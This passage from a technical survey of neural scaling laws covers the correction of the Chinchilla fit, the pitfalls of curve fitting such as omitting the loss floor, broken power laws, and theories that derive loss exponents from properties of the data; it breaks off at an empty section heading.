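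A straight line can have a high R² even when the training setup has distorted its exponent. The lines with exponents of 0.835 and 0.497 fit almost equally well, so an analyst could not have told from the first line alone that it reflected a badly chosen warmup. The distortion also fades with scale, because the last layer becomes a small share of the compute and any fixed warmup becomes a small part of the training run. Extrapolating the first line would therefore have applied a small-model problem to large models that did not have it.

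### The error in the Chinchilla fit

Hoffmann's team estimated the best division of compute between model size and data in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes on different amounts of data, trained models of different sizes with the same compute, and fitted the formula above to all the runs. The first two methods gave about 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla's budget, while the published formula implied about 70.

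Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found out why in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a figure in the Chinchilla paper's PDF, using each dot's position to get a run's model size and compute, and its color to get the loss. They then refitted the formula to 240 runs.

| Constant | Published | Refitted | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
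| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| β/(α+β) | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

One cause was that Hoffmann's team averaged the error over runs instead of adding it up. The fitting program adjusts the constants until the error stops improving, and with the team's settings, averaging made it stop too early. The team confirmed the mistake. The other cause was that the paper rounded the fitted β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

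The early stopping also made the result look far too certain. Hoffmann's team estimated their uncertainty by refitting the formula to resampled data, but the program barely moved from its starting point each time, so they reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times wider and calculated that the published precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

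The blog Shape of Code reported errors in the data that the first version of the correction extracted from the PDF. In 2026, however, Sun and Xiao decoded the same figure automatically in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* and again found that the interval needed correcting.

The corrected formula agrees with the other two methods on about 20 tokens per parameter. The published constants were still not useless, as a comparison of the losses that the two versions predict makes clear:

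| Parameters | Tokens | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.79 | 1.88 |

The two versions predict indistinguishable losses in the middle of the data, although one value of B is five times the other. Their predictions diverge only at scales larger than any run in the fit. By the last row, the published version predicts a loss below the refitted version's floor, so at least one of them gives the wrong limit for the loss achievable with unlimited compute.

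### Leaving out the floor

The floor matters even more to anyone who fits a straight line. Take the published Chinchilla constants and assume unlimited data, so that the loss is 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34. The true exponent of the excess loss is 0.34 everywhere. On a log-log plot of the total loss, the slope looks very different:

| Parameters | Loss | Apparent exponent up to the next row |
|---|---|---|
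| 10^7 | 3.38 | 0.14 |
| 10^8 | 2.46 | 0.08 |
| 10^9 | 2.04 | 0.04 |
| 10^10 | 1.85 | 0.02 |
| 10^11 | 1.76 | – |

The apparent exponent at any point is α times the share of the loss that lies above the floor, E. That share is about 17% at a billion parameters and 9% at ten billion, so the slope between them is about 0.04, or an eighth of α. This low value is an artifact of ignoring E. It also extrapolates poorly to larger models, since a line through the two points predicts a loss of 1.68 at 100 billion parameters, which is below the floor.

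Estimates of how loss scales with compute differ in a similar way. Kaplan's team reported an exponent of 0.057 without a floor, while the Chinchilla constants, which include a floor, imply 0.155, or 0.178 after refitting. Pearce and Song simulated losses from the Chinchilla formula, restricted them to Kaplan's model sizes and left out the embeddings. When they fitted a line without a floor, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069. Most of the threefold difference therefore came from the analysis rather than the models. Kaplan's form also fitted the simulated data well over that range, which may be why his team chose it.

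With an exponent of 0.057, halving the whole loss takes about 190,000 times the compute, while with an exponent of 0.178, halving the part above the floor takes about 50 times. These results are compatible because they concern different quantities, but a theorist who wants to derive the exponent of language-model loss has to know which quantity it describes. Porian and colleagues, who included a floor and used different data, found an exponent of about 0.1.

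### How reliable fitting practice is

Many published scaling laws cannot be checked as thoroughly as Chinchilla's. Of the 51 papers in Li and colleagues' survey, 45 give a quantified scaling law, but only 28 describe how they fitted the curve. Nineteen provide analysis code, and 17 provide the scores or the trained models. Fifteen do not explain how they counted parameters or compute, the detail that made Kaplan's results differ from Chinchilla's.

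Most of the papers that state their number of data points used fewer than 50, and some used only four. Only 13 of the 51 papers trained a model with more than two billion parameters.

Li and colleagues also refitted three sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, varying one choice at a time, and every choice affected the result. For example, when they started the fitting program from Hoffmann's published constants, it returned nearly the same constants, although a wider search found a better fit. On their own runs, the wider search often gave the result furthest from Chinchilla's. When they fitted Kaplan's formula, it consistently implied that the best amount of training data was a single data point. They caution that Kaplan's paper gives too little detail to tell whether their fitting method matched the one Kaplan used.

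The choice of runs can determine the estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters. When Li and colleagues dropped all runs with more than 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted formula put the best ratio for large budgets below 18. It put the ratio above 22 when they instead dropped runs with fewer than 22.

If every run uses exactly 20 tokens per parameter and both exponents are 0.35, the size and data terms fall at the same rate as models grow, so the runs can determine only their sum. The constants A = 480 and B = 2,090 then fit exactly as well as A = 1,213 and B = 0. But at 100 tokens per parameter, the first pair predicts an excess loss of 0.64 for a billion-parameter model, while the second predicts 0.86.

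*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves a general version of this. When all runs share one tokens-per-parameter ratio and α and β are close, the variance of the estimate of A is at least proportional to 1/(α − β)². The refitted Chinchilla exponents differ by only 0.018, which is close to the worst case. This problem matters because developers now often train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to run.

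### Other formulas

The Chinchilla formula assumes that finite model size and finite data make separate contributions to the loss, which add together. *Skaling* (2026) tests an alternative that keeps Chinchilla's exponents but lets size and data interact, as in Kaplan's formula. On a large set of runs called Farseer, the new formula's error was about a third of Chinchilla's when predicting larger models and less than half when predicting more data. For the furthest predictions, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.32 for the new formula and 2.46 for Chinchilla. When the formulas were fitted to a sparser selection of runs, the new formula's error on the furthest predictions was a sixth of Chinchilla's. Both formulas had an R² above 0.99 on the full set, so R² is again a poor guide to how well a curve extrapolates. The comparison suggests that adding the two contributions is an approximation,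 and theories that derive it exactly may be deriving the wrong formula.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues allow the exponent itself to change. Their broken power law is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

where y is the loss or another score and x is the quantity that grows. Suppose there is one break, at d₁. Well below it the last factor is close to 1, and the exponent of the part above a is −c₀. Well above it the exponent is −(c₀ + c₁). The constant f₁ sets how sharp the bend is. With no breaks the formula reduces to an ordinary power law with a floor.

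"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" compared the broken power law with four simpler formulas by fitting each to the smaller runs and predicting the larger ones. The broken power law was the most accurate on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the next-best formulas were the most accurate on 14% and 10%. This is good evidence that many scaling curves bend, especially those of task scores.

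A sum of two power laws, b·x^(−c) + g·x^(−h), also bends on a log-log plot, but it can only become shallower. The slower-falling term eventually dominates, as with the failure rates over repeated attempts. The two exponents also determine how sharply the curve bends. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a sum is a special case of a broken power law, with the sharpness fixed. If h is zero, the second term is a floor. A very small h would be hard to tell from a floor, since a term with an exponent of −0.01 falls by only 2.3% when x grows tenfold.

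Their unified formula extends broken power laws to several quantities at once, such as model size, data, training steps and learning rate. It can describe a loss that falls and then rises, as happens when the learning rate is too high or a model sees the same data too often. On the data from Hoffmann's team, its typical error in predicting held-out losses was about 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the Chinchilla formula. The unified formula gave the best predictions on 8 of 9 language tasks and 14 of 23 image tasks.

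### What flexible formulas gain and lose

An ordinary power law with a floor has three constants, and each break adds three more. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough breaks, their formula can fit any smooth curve. A good fit is therefore no evidence for the formula, and only its predictions outside the fitted data can test it.

The 2026 paper tests three simplified versions of the unified formula, which can in principle approximate the same curves but make fewer assumptions about how the parts combine. The full version usually predicted better. On one set of recurrent networks, the version with the fewest assumptions had five times the error of the plain Chinchilla formula. Much of the unified formula's success therefore seems to come from its extra assumptions, which a theory of learning could try to explain.

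A more flexible formula also doesn't help predict a sharp break that lies beyond the data. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers and found a break at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, and still needed points up to 415 examples to predict the rest.

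Data from before a break can reveal it in advance if the change is gradual but not if it is sharp, whichever formula the analyst uses. Suppose c₁ = 2 and the break is sharp, with f₁ = 0.05. Halfway to the break, (x/d₁)^(1/f₁) is 0.5^20, or about one in a million, and the break changes the curve by only one part in ten million, which no realistic experiment could detect. With a gradual break, f₁ = 1, the curve at the same point is already 56% lower than it would be without the break.

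### How far the predictions have held

Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far scaling laws can be reliably extrapolated. Most of the papers they surveyed report no meaningful check. The rest mainly compare the fitted curve with models a few orders of magnitude larger than those used to fit it.

Studies vary widely in how strongly they test their fitted curves. Porian and colleagues fitted their loss curve to runs of up to about 2.6 × 10^19 operations, then trained one model with three times that compute, and its loss fell on the predicted trend. They also extrapolated their curve for the best model size to Chinchilla's compute budget, about 23,000 times their largest fitted budget, and came within 15% of Chinchilla's size. This agreement is impressive, but Chinchilla's size was itself extrapolated from smaller runs, and nobody trained a range of models at that budget to find out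 which size was best.

Chinchilla's strong performance supports training smaller models on more data, but it does not confirm the published formula. Under that formula, the optimal model would have been much smaller than Chinchilla and trained on over three times as many tokens per parameter.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues report accurate predictions of task performance much further out, at more than 100,000 times the largest scale in the fit. But they made these predictions after the larger results existed. For GPT-3, they fitted seven model sizes and predicted the eighth, using tasks they chose because the scores were steady enough for this to work. A curve with one break has six constants, so seven points barely test whether it is the right curve. They say that accurate prediction on many other tasks would take considerably more than seven sizes. Their results establish that one can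 often find a curve that extrapolates correctly, which is easier than choosing the curve in advance.

A forecast should therefore come with an estimate of its uncertainty. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated theirs by refitting the formula to 4,000 resampled versions of the data. This measures how much the constants could vary if the formula is right, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the formula stops fitting the data.

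A Bayesian forecast can include the possibility of a break in the curve. The analyst starts with a range of possible curves, some with breaks, gives each a prior probability, and updates that probability according to how well the curve fits the data. The forecast is then a spread of outcomes instead of a single line. Suppose a break has the same unknown probability p of occurring in every tenfold increase in compute, and a developer has seen four such increases without one. If the analyst initially considered every value of p equally likely, the chance of at least one break in the next three increases is 3/8, or 38%. If the analyst strongly expected smoothness, with a prior density for p proportional to (1 − p)^18, the chance is 12%. The two figures differ only because of the prior, and only runs at larger scales could show which prior was better.

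## Loss exponents inherited from the data

Fitting a loss curve gives its exponent but doesn't explain it. In one family of theories, the exponent comes from the training data. These theories differ over which property of the data matters: how often each skill is useful, the number of dimensions along which the data vary, the strength of their correlations, or the distance over which words in a text depend on one another. Researchers can test each theory by calculating the exponent from the data in advance, or by altering the data and checking whether the exponent changes as predicted. Rival theories explain power-law loss curves without assuming a power law in the data.

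### Skills learned in order of frequency

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyzed about the simplest learner that can produce such a curve. Each example has one feature, drawn from an endless list, and the feature determines the right answer. The learner memorizes every feature it meets and makes an error only on new ones. If feature i has frequency θ_i, the chance of an error after n examples is

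E(n) = Σ θ_i·(1 − θ_i)^n

Each term is exponential in n, so this is another mixture of exponentials, like the average practice curve.

Suppose the frequencies follow a Zipf-like law, so that the k-th most common feature has frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)). After n examples, the learner has probably seen the features with frequency above about 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/(α+1)). The combined frequency of features beyond rank k falls as k^(−α), so the error falls as n^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 1, ten thousand examples cover roughly the first hundred features, and the error falls as n^(−1/2).

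Hutter also showed that the error can follow a power law even when the feature frequencies do not. If each feature is half as common as the one before, the frequencies fall exponentially, yet the error still falls as 1/n. A power law in the error is therefore weak evidence of Zipf-like data. The exponent is more informative, because in this model an exponent well below 1, as real networks have, requires frequencies that fall more slowly than exponentially. Discrete pieces of knowledge do not by themselves produce a power law in the error. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes data built from a hierarchy of rules, on which the error of deep networks falls in a single S-shaped curve.

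Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied a similar idea to neural networks. They suppose that prediction depends on many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th quantum helps on a share of the data proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and each reduces the loss equally where it applies, then the excess loss of a network that has learned the first n is proportional to

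Σ_{k>n} k^(−(α+1)) ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ k^(−(α+1)) dk = n^(−α)/α

A model learns each quantum abruptly, but the total loss looks smooth because each new quantum removes only a small part of the remaining excess loss. After n quanta, learning one more reduces the excess loss by a fraction of about α/n. With α = 0.4, the reduction is about 4% after ten quanta and 0.04% after a thousand.

To turn this into a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum uses the same number of parameters. The number of quanta learned is then proportional to model size, and the exponent for model size is α. For data, they assume that a network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn a quantum. The data needed to learn a quantum is then inversely proportional to its frequency, and the exponent for data is α/(α+1), as in Hutter's model.

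They tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. For each subtask, the network had to determine whether a different set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped at a different scale, while the average loss fell roughly as the theory predicts. This shows that the mechanism can work on data designed to suit it.

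The test on language was much weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by which parameters mattered for each prediction. One group involved continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24. The models' loss exponent of 0.083 implied a slope of −1.083, and the researchers put their method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

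That margin is too wide to test the theory. A slope of −1.24 means α = 0.24, so halving the excess loss would take 18 times as many quanta. With α = 0.083, it would take about 4,200 times as many. It is also unclear which exponent to compare. The theory concerns the loss above the floor, for which the refitted Chinchilla exponent is 0.348. That implies a slope of −1.348, which is also within the margin.

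The theory makes a sharper prediction about how the two exponents are related. If the exponent for model size is 0.348, the exponent for data should be 0.348/1.348, or 0.26. The refitted Chinchilla value is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02. Earlier studies also almost always found a data exponent slightly larger than the model-size exponent, but under the theory it should be smaller.

This does not rule out discrete skills, because the predicted relation depends on how networks acquire them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares two models with the same skills and frequencies. The exponent for training steps is α/(α+1) if the training time needed to learn n skills grows as n^(α+1), but α if that time grows in proportion to n. Zipf-like frequencies alone therefore do not fix the exponent. Such frequencies are also easy to find. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports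 power-law frequencies of board positions in Connect Four and Pentago games played by AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. On most tokens, the loss of the Pythia models improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Each of these tokens might depend on many quanta, or learning might be gradual. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work that split language-model loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. Such breakthroughs support part of the theory, but they do not show that the frequencies of the skills set the exponent.

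### Data on a low-dimensional surface

A photograph with a thousand pixels is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, but real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, such as the position of an object or the direction of the light. They therefore lie near a surface with fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that the number of these dimensions, d, determines the exponent for model size.

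Their argument treats learning as drawing a map of the surface. Divide it into small cubes of side s and let the network use a separate straight-line approximation in each. There are s^(−d) cubes, so the number of parameters N is proportional to s^(−d), and s is proportional to N^(−1/d). For a smooth function, the error of a straight-line approximation is proportional to s². The loss is the square of the error, or behaves like it when the network predicts probabilities, so

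L ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the side of the cubes reduces the excess loss by a factor of 16, but requires four times as many parameters if d = 2 and 1,024 times as many if d = 10. This may also explain why power laws can extend over so many orders of magnitude, since when d is large, even a modest gain in resolution spans a very wide range of model sizes.

Testing the theory on real data requires measuring d without using the loss curve. Sharma and Kaplan recorded the activity in a trained network's last hidden layer for many inputs and treated each recording as a point. They compared the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. The ratio of the two distances tends to be closer to 1 in higher dimensions, because volume grows faster with distance.

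The theory did well on artificial data. Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate a random "teacher" network with between 2 and 19 inputs, and 4/α closely matched the measured dimension. The theory also correctly predicted what happened when they changed the problem. When the target was the sum of one function of three inputs and another of six, the exponent depended on the dimension of the larger part rather than the total dimension. When they replaced the squared error with the error to the power p, the exponent changed to about 2p/d. Few theories of scaling have correctly predicted the size of an effect when researchers altered its proposed cause.

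Results on real data are mixed. Simple image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, matched the formula well, but the power laws on three other image sets were less clear. For language models, Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, while the measured dimension was above 90. Sharma and Kaplan note that the formula gives only a lower bound on the exponent, which can be larger if the data have a simple structure. This bound is easy to satisfy. It holds for Kaplan's exponent and even for the Chinchilla exponent of 0.348, which implies a dimension of only 11 or 12. The measured dimension is also doubtful, because the method is fairly accurate only up to about 20 dimensions, and tokens from a single passage gave a dimension of about 7.

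Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, found that the theory's prediction fails on a much simpler problem. They trained networks to compute y = x² from a single input, so d = 1 and the loss should fall as N^(−4), where N is the number of neurons. They trained 1,000 networks at each size they tried, from 10 to 50 neurons. With piecewise-linear neurons, as the theory assumes, the loss began to fall as N^(−4) but soon slowed to N^(−1). With a smoothed version of these neurons, it fell as N^(−1) throughout.

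They explain the slower rate by averaging. A wide network contains many small groups of neurons that each approximate x² with a different error, and averaging n independent approximations reduces the squared error by a factor of n. According to a note on the paper, this theory is "questionable" but the experiments are still valid. The experiments alone show that the dimension of the data does not always set the exponent. A single smoothed neuron can in principle approximate x² as closely as desired, but training does not find that solution, so the exponent here depends partly on how networks learn.

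Liu and Tegmark also note that their explanation might fit language models. A transformer's width usually grows as the cube root of its number of parameters, so a loss that falls as 1/width has an exponent of 1/3 in the number of parameters, close to the published Chinchilla value of 0.34. They leave open whether the match is a coincidence, and one exponent matched after the fact is little evidence either way.

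### The spectrum of the data

Another approach starts from the covariance of the data, which describes how strongly each pair of measurements, such as two pixels, varies together. The covariance breaks down into independent patterns of variation, each with a strength called its eigenvalue. In photographs, the strongest patterns include overall brightness and broad gradients of light, and the weak ones carry fine detail. The eigenvalues, listed from largest to smallest, form the spectrum.

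*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) derives the loss from this spectrum for linear models, which combine a fixed set of features with adjustable weights. Very wide neural networks can behave like linear models. If a model trained on D examples captures about the first D patterns, its excess loss is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. When the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), that sum falls as D^(−α), by the same integral as in the quantization model, with patterns in place of skills. The loss falls in the same way with the number of features, so both exponents equal α. The refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are compatible with equal exponents, although the derivation assumes models trained to completion, which the Chinchilla models were not.

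The spectrum also connects this theory with the data manifold. For a sufficiently smooth model on a d-dimensional manifold, the i-th eigenvalue must fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)), where t measures the smoothness. If the eigenvalues fall no faster than this, the loss exponent is t/d, inversely proportional to d as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* instead connects the manifold with discrete skills. It models a data set as clusters that form at random, as in percolation physics. Depending on the conditions, the data form either one dominant manifold or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law.

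Bahri and colleagues distinguish this regime from another in which the data hardly matter. When a network is already much wider than its data set requires, widening it further only reduces random variation between networks, and the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks as 1/width. They found exponents close to 1 across a range of architectures and data sets. An exponent well below 1 may therefore carry information about the data, but an exponent of 1 is poor evidence about them.

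They also merged the 100 categories of an image collection into a few broad ones, which made the task easier but left the exponent for data unchanged. Adding random noise to the images changed it considerably. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the images than on the categories used to label them, which fits theories based on the data's spectrum or manifold. But they did not predict how much a given amount of noise should change the exponent, and in their experiments on standard image sets the relation between exponent and dimension was unclear.

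In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) measured the spectra of CIFAR-10 images and numerical representations of Wikipedia text. In both, the eigenvalues followed an approximate power law over a few orders of magnitude. They then solved a model that applies a fixed, random linear map to artificial data and trains only the weights on the map's outputs. In a result they summarize as "power-law in, power-law out", the loss followed a power law when the data's spectrum did, but not when the data was purely random and lacked such a spectrum.

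The input spectrum only needs to look like a power law over the relevant range. Maloney and colleagues note that a log-normal spectrum that did so would work equally well, so the loss curve cannot show which process produced the spectrum. The spectrum's exponent may also change as the data passes through a network. In Maloney and colleagues' image data, it decreased slightly after one random nonlinear layer. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) describes the decay of the spectrum as only one of the factors that control scaling exponents.

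The solvable model predicts where the power law should end. Its artificial data have a finite number of underlying patterns, and the power law holds only while that number is much larger than both the model size and the data set size. Nobody knows the corresponding number for natural text, so the prediction cannot yet be applied to models trained on it.

The model also supports the view that these statistics explain the power law but not the capabilities of large models. Its data are Gaussian, so the covariance describes them completely, and they contain no grammar, facts or rules of arithmetic. Its random map is never trained, yet the loss still falls as a power law. A network could therefore follow a clean scaling law on data from which it could learn no skill, and language models' ability to write code must come from structure that the covariance leaves out.

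This argument seems right, but it shows only that a suitable covariance is enough to produce a power law, not that covariance sets the exponent of language models, which learn their features. Bahri and colleagues found that trained features scale noticeably better than random ones, so a theory with fixed features probably gives the wrong exponent for networks that learn theirs.

### Predicting the exponent from text

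Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) produced the most direct test so far in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They calculated the exponent for language models from two statistics of the text, with no adjustable constants. Their theory covers the case in which only more text, rather than a larger network or longer training, would lower the loss.

A network trained on little text can learn how neighboring words go together, but not how a word depends on one thirty tokens earlier, because that dependence is too weak to distinguish from chance in a small sample. More text makes weaker dependences detectable, so the network can use context from further back. Cagnetta and colleagues call the greatest usable distance the prediction horizon.

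1. Correlations weaken with distance. For each distance n, count how often each token appears n places after each other token, and subtract the frequency expected if the two were unrelated. The strength of the strongest pattern in the resulting table falls as n^(−β), where β is the correlation exponent.
2. A finite text makes these counts noisy. With P tokens of text, the noise is proportional to 1/√P. The pattern at distance n stands out only if n^(−β) is larger than the noise, which requires P to be at least proportional to n^(2β). The horizon n* therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)).
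3. Longer context makes the next token easier to predict. Let H_n be the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach from the previous n tokens. It falls toward a floor H_∞, and the part above the floor shrinks as n^(−γ), where γ is the entropy exponent.
4. If the network makes nearly the best possible use of the context within its horizon, its loss is close to H_n at n = n*. Substituting the horizon from step 2 gives an excess loss proportional to (P^(1/(2β)))^(−γ), or P^(−γ/(2β)).

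The exponent for data is therefore

α = γ/(2β)

A large γ means additional context helps a lot, so the loss falls faster as data grow. A large β means correlations fade quickly with distance, so extending the horizon takes more data. With γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, for example, doubling the horizon takes 3.4 times as much text and lowers the excess loss by 20%.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured β by counting pairs of tokens. Counting would not work for γ, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. With their vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, there are 67 million possible contexts of two tokens and 550 billion of three. They therefore estimated H_n from the losses of trained networks at each context length. For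 short contexts, these losses approached a limit as the training data grew, and several architectures gave similar limits.

To measure the loss exponent itself, they trained separate transformers from scratch on different amounts of text. Most of these models had about 98 million parameters. They also checked whether larger models did better.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
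| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted loss exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted to the first 5 points | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Fitted to the most points | 0.149–0.175 (12 points) | 0.147–0.161 (8 points) |

The last two rows are 95% confidence intervals. The agreement is good, especially for a formula with no free parameters. On TinyStories, however, the fitted exponent falls from about 0.186 to 0.162 as the fit includes larger data sets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail as the horizon approaches the longest context a network can read, which may explain the drift.

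### The collapse and its limits

The theory also predicts how the loss should fall at each context length. Let L_n be the network's loss when it predicts from n previous tokens. For large n, L_n should start to benefit from the more distant tokens only once P reaches about n^(2β), and it should end at a lower level, proportional to n^(−γ). Plotting n^γ·L_n against P/n^(2β) should therefore make the curves for all context lengths coincide, and they nearly did on both collections of text.

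This collapse is stronger evidence than the collapse of the animal growth curves, which coincided for a wide range of exponents. On TinyStories, it became visibly worse when Cagnetta and colleagues moved β outside its measured range of 0.88 ± 0.06, or γ outside 0.31 to 0.34. The vertical alignment is partly built in, because γ came from the same kind of curves. But the horizontal alignment was not guaranteed, because β came from counting tokens.

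The exception was LLaMA-style networks trained on TinyStories, whose curves aligned best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. According to the formula, a β of 0.65 would give a loss exponent of 0.25, but the measured loss is compatible with 0.185. The two tests therefore imply different values of β for this architecture, and Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

Another weakness is that the fits ignore the floor, H_∞. The derivation concerns the loss above H_∞, but γ and the loss exponent come from straight lines fitted to the total loss on log-log plots, which makes both exponents too small. If the two fits cover similar losses, both exponents shrink by about the same proportion, so the formula could still connect them correctly. But the values in the table are not the exponents of the excess loss, so it would be wrong to compare 0.185 with Chinchilla's 0.366 or to extrapolate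 it far.

The derivation also assumes that the network learns quickly within the horizon. A network could detect that distant tokens matter long before it learned to use them well. If the loss from this imperfect use falls as P^(−δ), the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β), so the formula holds only when δ is larger. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens, and in every case the loss approached its limit faster than the predicted overall rate.

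They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks, for kernel methods (which compare inputs using a fixed measure of similarity), and for n-gram models, which predict by looking up earlier occurrences of the same few words. An n-gram model has to learn each of those 550 billion three-token contexts separately, so a longer horizon helps it little. Deep networks can apply what they learn from one context to many others. So even in this theory, the data set the exponent only for architectures that learn quickly enough. Some architectures might exceed that exponent, as convolutional networks do in some simple artificial languages, where they can apply a pattern learned at one position to all the others.

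The experiments reached a horizon of only a few tens of tokens, whereas frontier models train on trillions of tokens and can read contexts of more than 100,000. The WikiText estimates rest on especially few points, with three context lengths for the central estimate of γ and six distances, up to 32 tokens, for that of β. Beyond about 32 tokens, the correlations in WikiText appear to follow a different power law, in which case the theory implies that the loss exponent could change once there is enough text to extend the horizon past that point. The theory thus predicts where the curve may bend, which a fit to smaller data sets could not do, but nobody has yet tested this prediction.

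Simon, Kunin and colleagues wrote that no framework could reliably predict deep learning exponents across realistic settings. Cagnetta and colleagues have come closest for language, but two collections of text are too few to overturn that judgment. Their predicted exponents, 0.185 and 0.141, differ by only about 1.6 times their combined standard error, so the comparison is a weak test of whether the exponent changes with the text as the formula requires. Researchers could run a more demanding test by shuffling the sentences within each story, which would weaken the long-range correlations but leave every sentence intact. They could then measure the new γ and β and publish the predicted exponent before training the networks.

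## Power-law loss without power laws in the data

Most theories that trace the loss exponent to the data start from a power law in the data, whether in the usefulness of skills, its spectrum or the correlations between words. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov removed such power laws from the data and still found one in the loss. A group at MIT argues that the exponents of language models come from generic features of the networks and depend almost not at all on the text. This claim contradicts the prediction of the exponent from the text's statistics.

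### Random walks on random graphs

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov linked random pairs of nodes to build a graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links. They generated text by a random walk on this graph, in which each node visited is a token and the next is chosen with equal probability from its neighbors. This text contains no power law. Nodes have similar numbers of neighbors, about 13 on average, so tokens are similarly common, and the correlation between tokens decays exponentially with their distance in the text.

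They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next node. Above a fitted floor, the loss fell as a power law with an average exponent of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. An exponential curve with a floor had about 7 times the power law's mean squared error for model size and 24 times for data. But the exponential is a weak alternative, and the comparison doesn't rule out other curves that flatten gradually. A graph of 1,000 nodes gave exponents of 0.67 and 0.68. A graph whose links do follow a power law gave similar results to the others, with a slightly worse fit for model size.

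Even a learner that only counts how often each node follows each other node would show a power law in data. After D tokens, its estimated probabilities are off by an amount proportional to 1/√D. Cross-entropy is lowest when the estimates are exact, so close to that minimum the excess loss is proportional to the square of the error, or 1/D. Counting therefore gives a power law with exponent 1 for any finite table of probabilities. The transformers' exponent of 0.75 is more puzzling, because it means that they gain less from extra data than counting does. None of the mechanisms that the MIT group proposes predicts this value.

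### From word pairs to natural text

The same experimenters then moved toward real language in steps. They started with the simplest text, generated by a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before, with probabilities taken from a large collection of educational web pages. Next they used text generated by transformers with one or two layers trained on that collection, and finally the collection itself. The fitted floor of the loss roughly measures how unpredictable each text is.

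| Training text | Floor | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram model | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| One-layer transformer's output | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Two-layer transformer's output | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural text | 3.18 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Changing the text therefore roughly halved the exponent for model size but barely changed the exponent for data. This result is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the text doesn't affect the exponents, although we can't tell from it which property of the text matters.

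The training method may also matter. These runs used maximal update parameterization, a set of rules for adjusting initial weights and learning rates as networks get wider. With the standard rules, the exponent for model size on natural text was 0.35 instead of 0.5. But the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, and Barkeshli and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

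### Crowded features and the 1/width law

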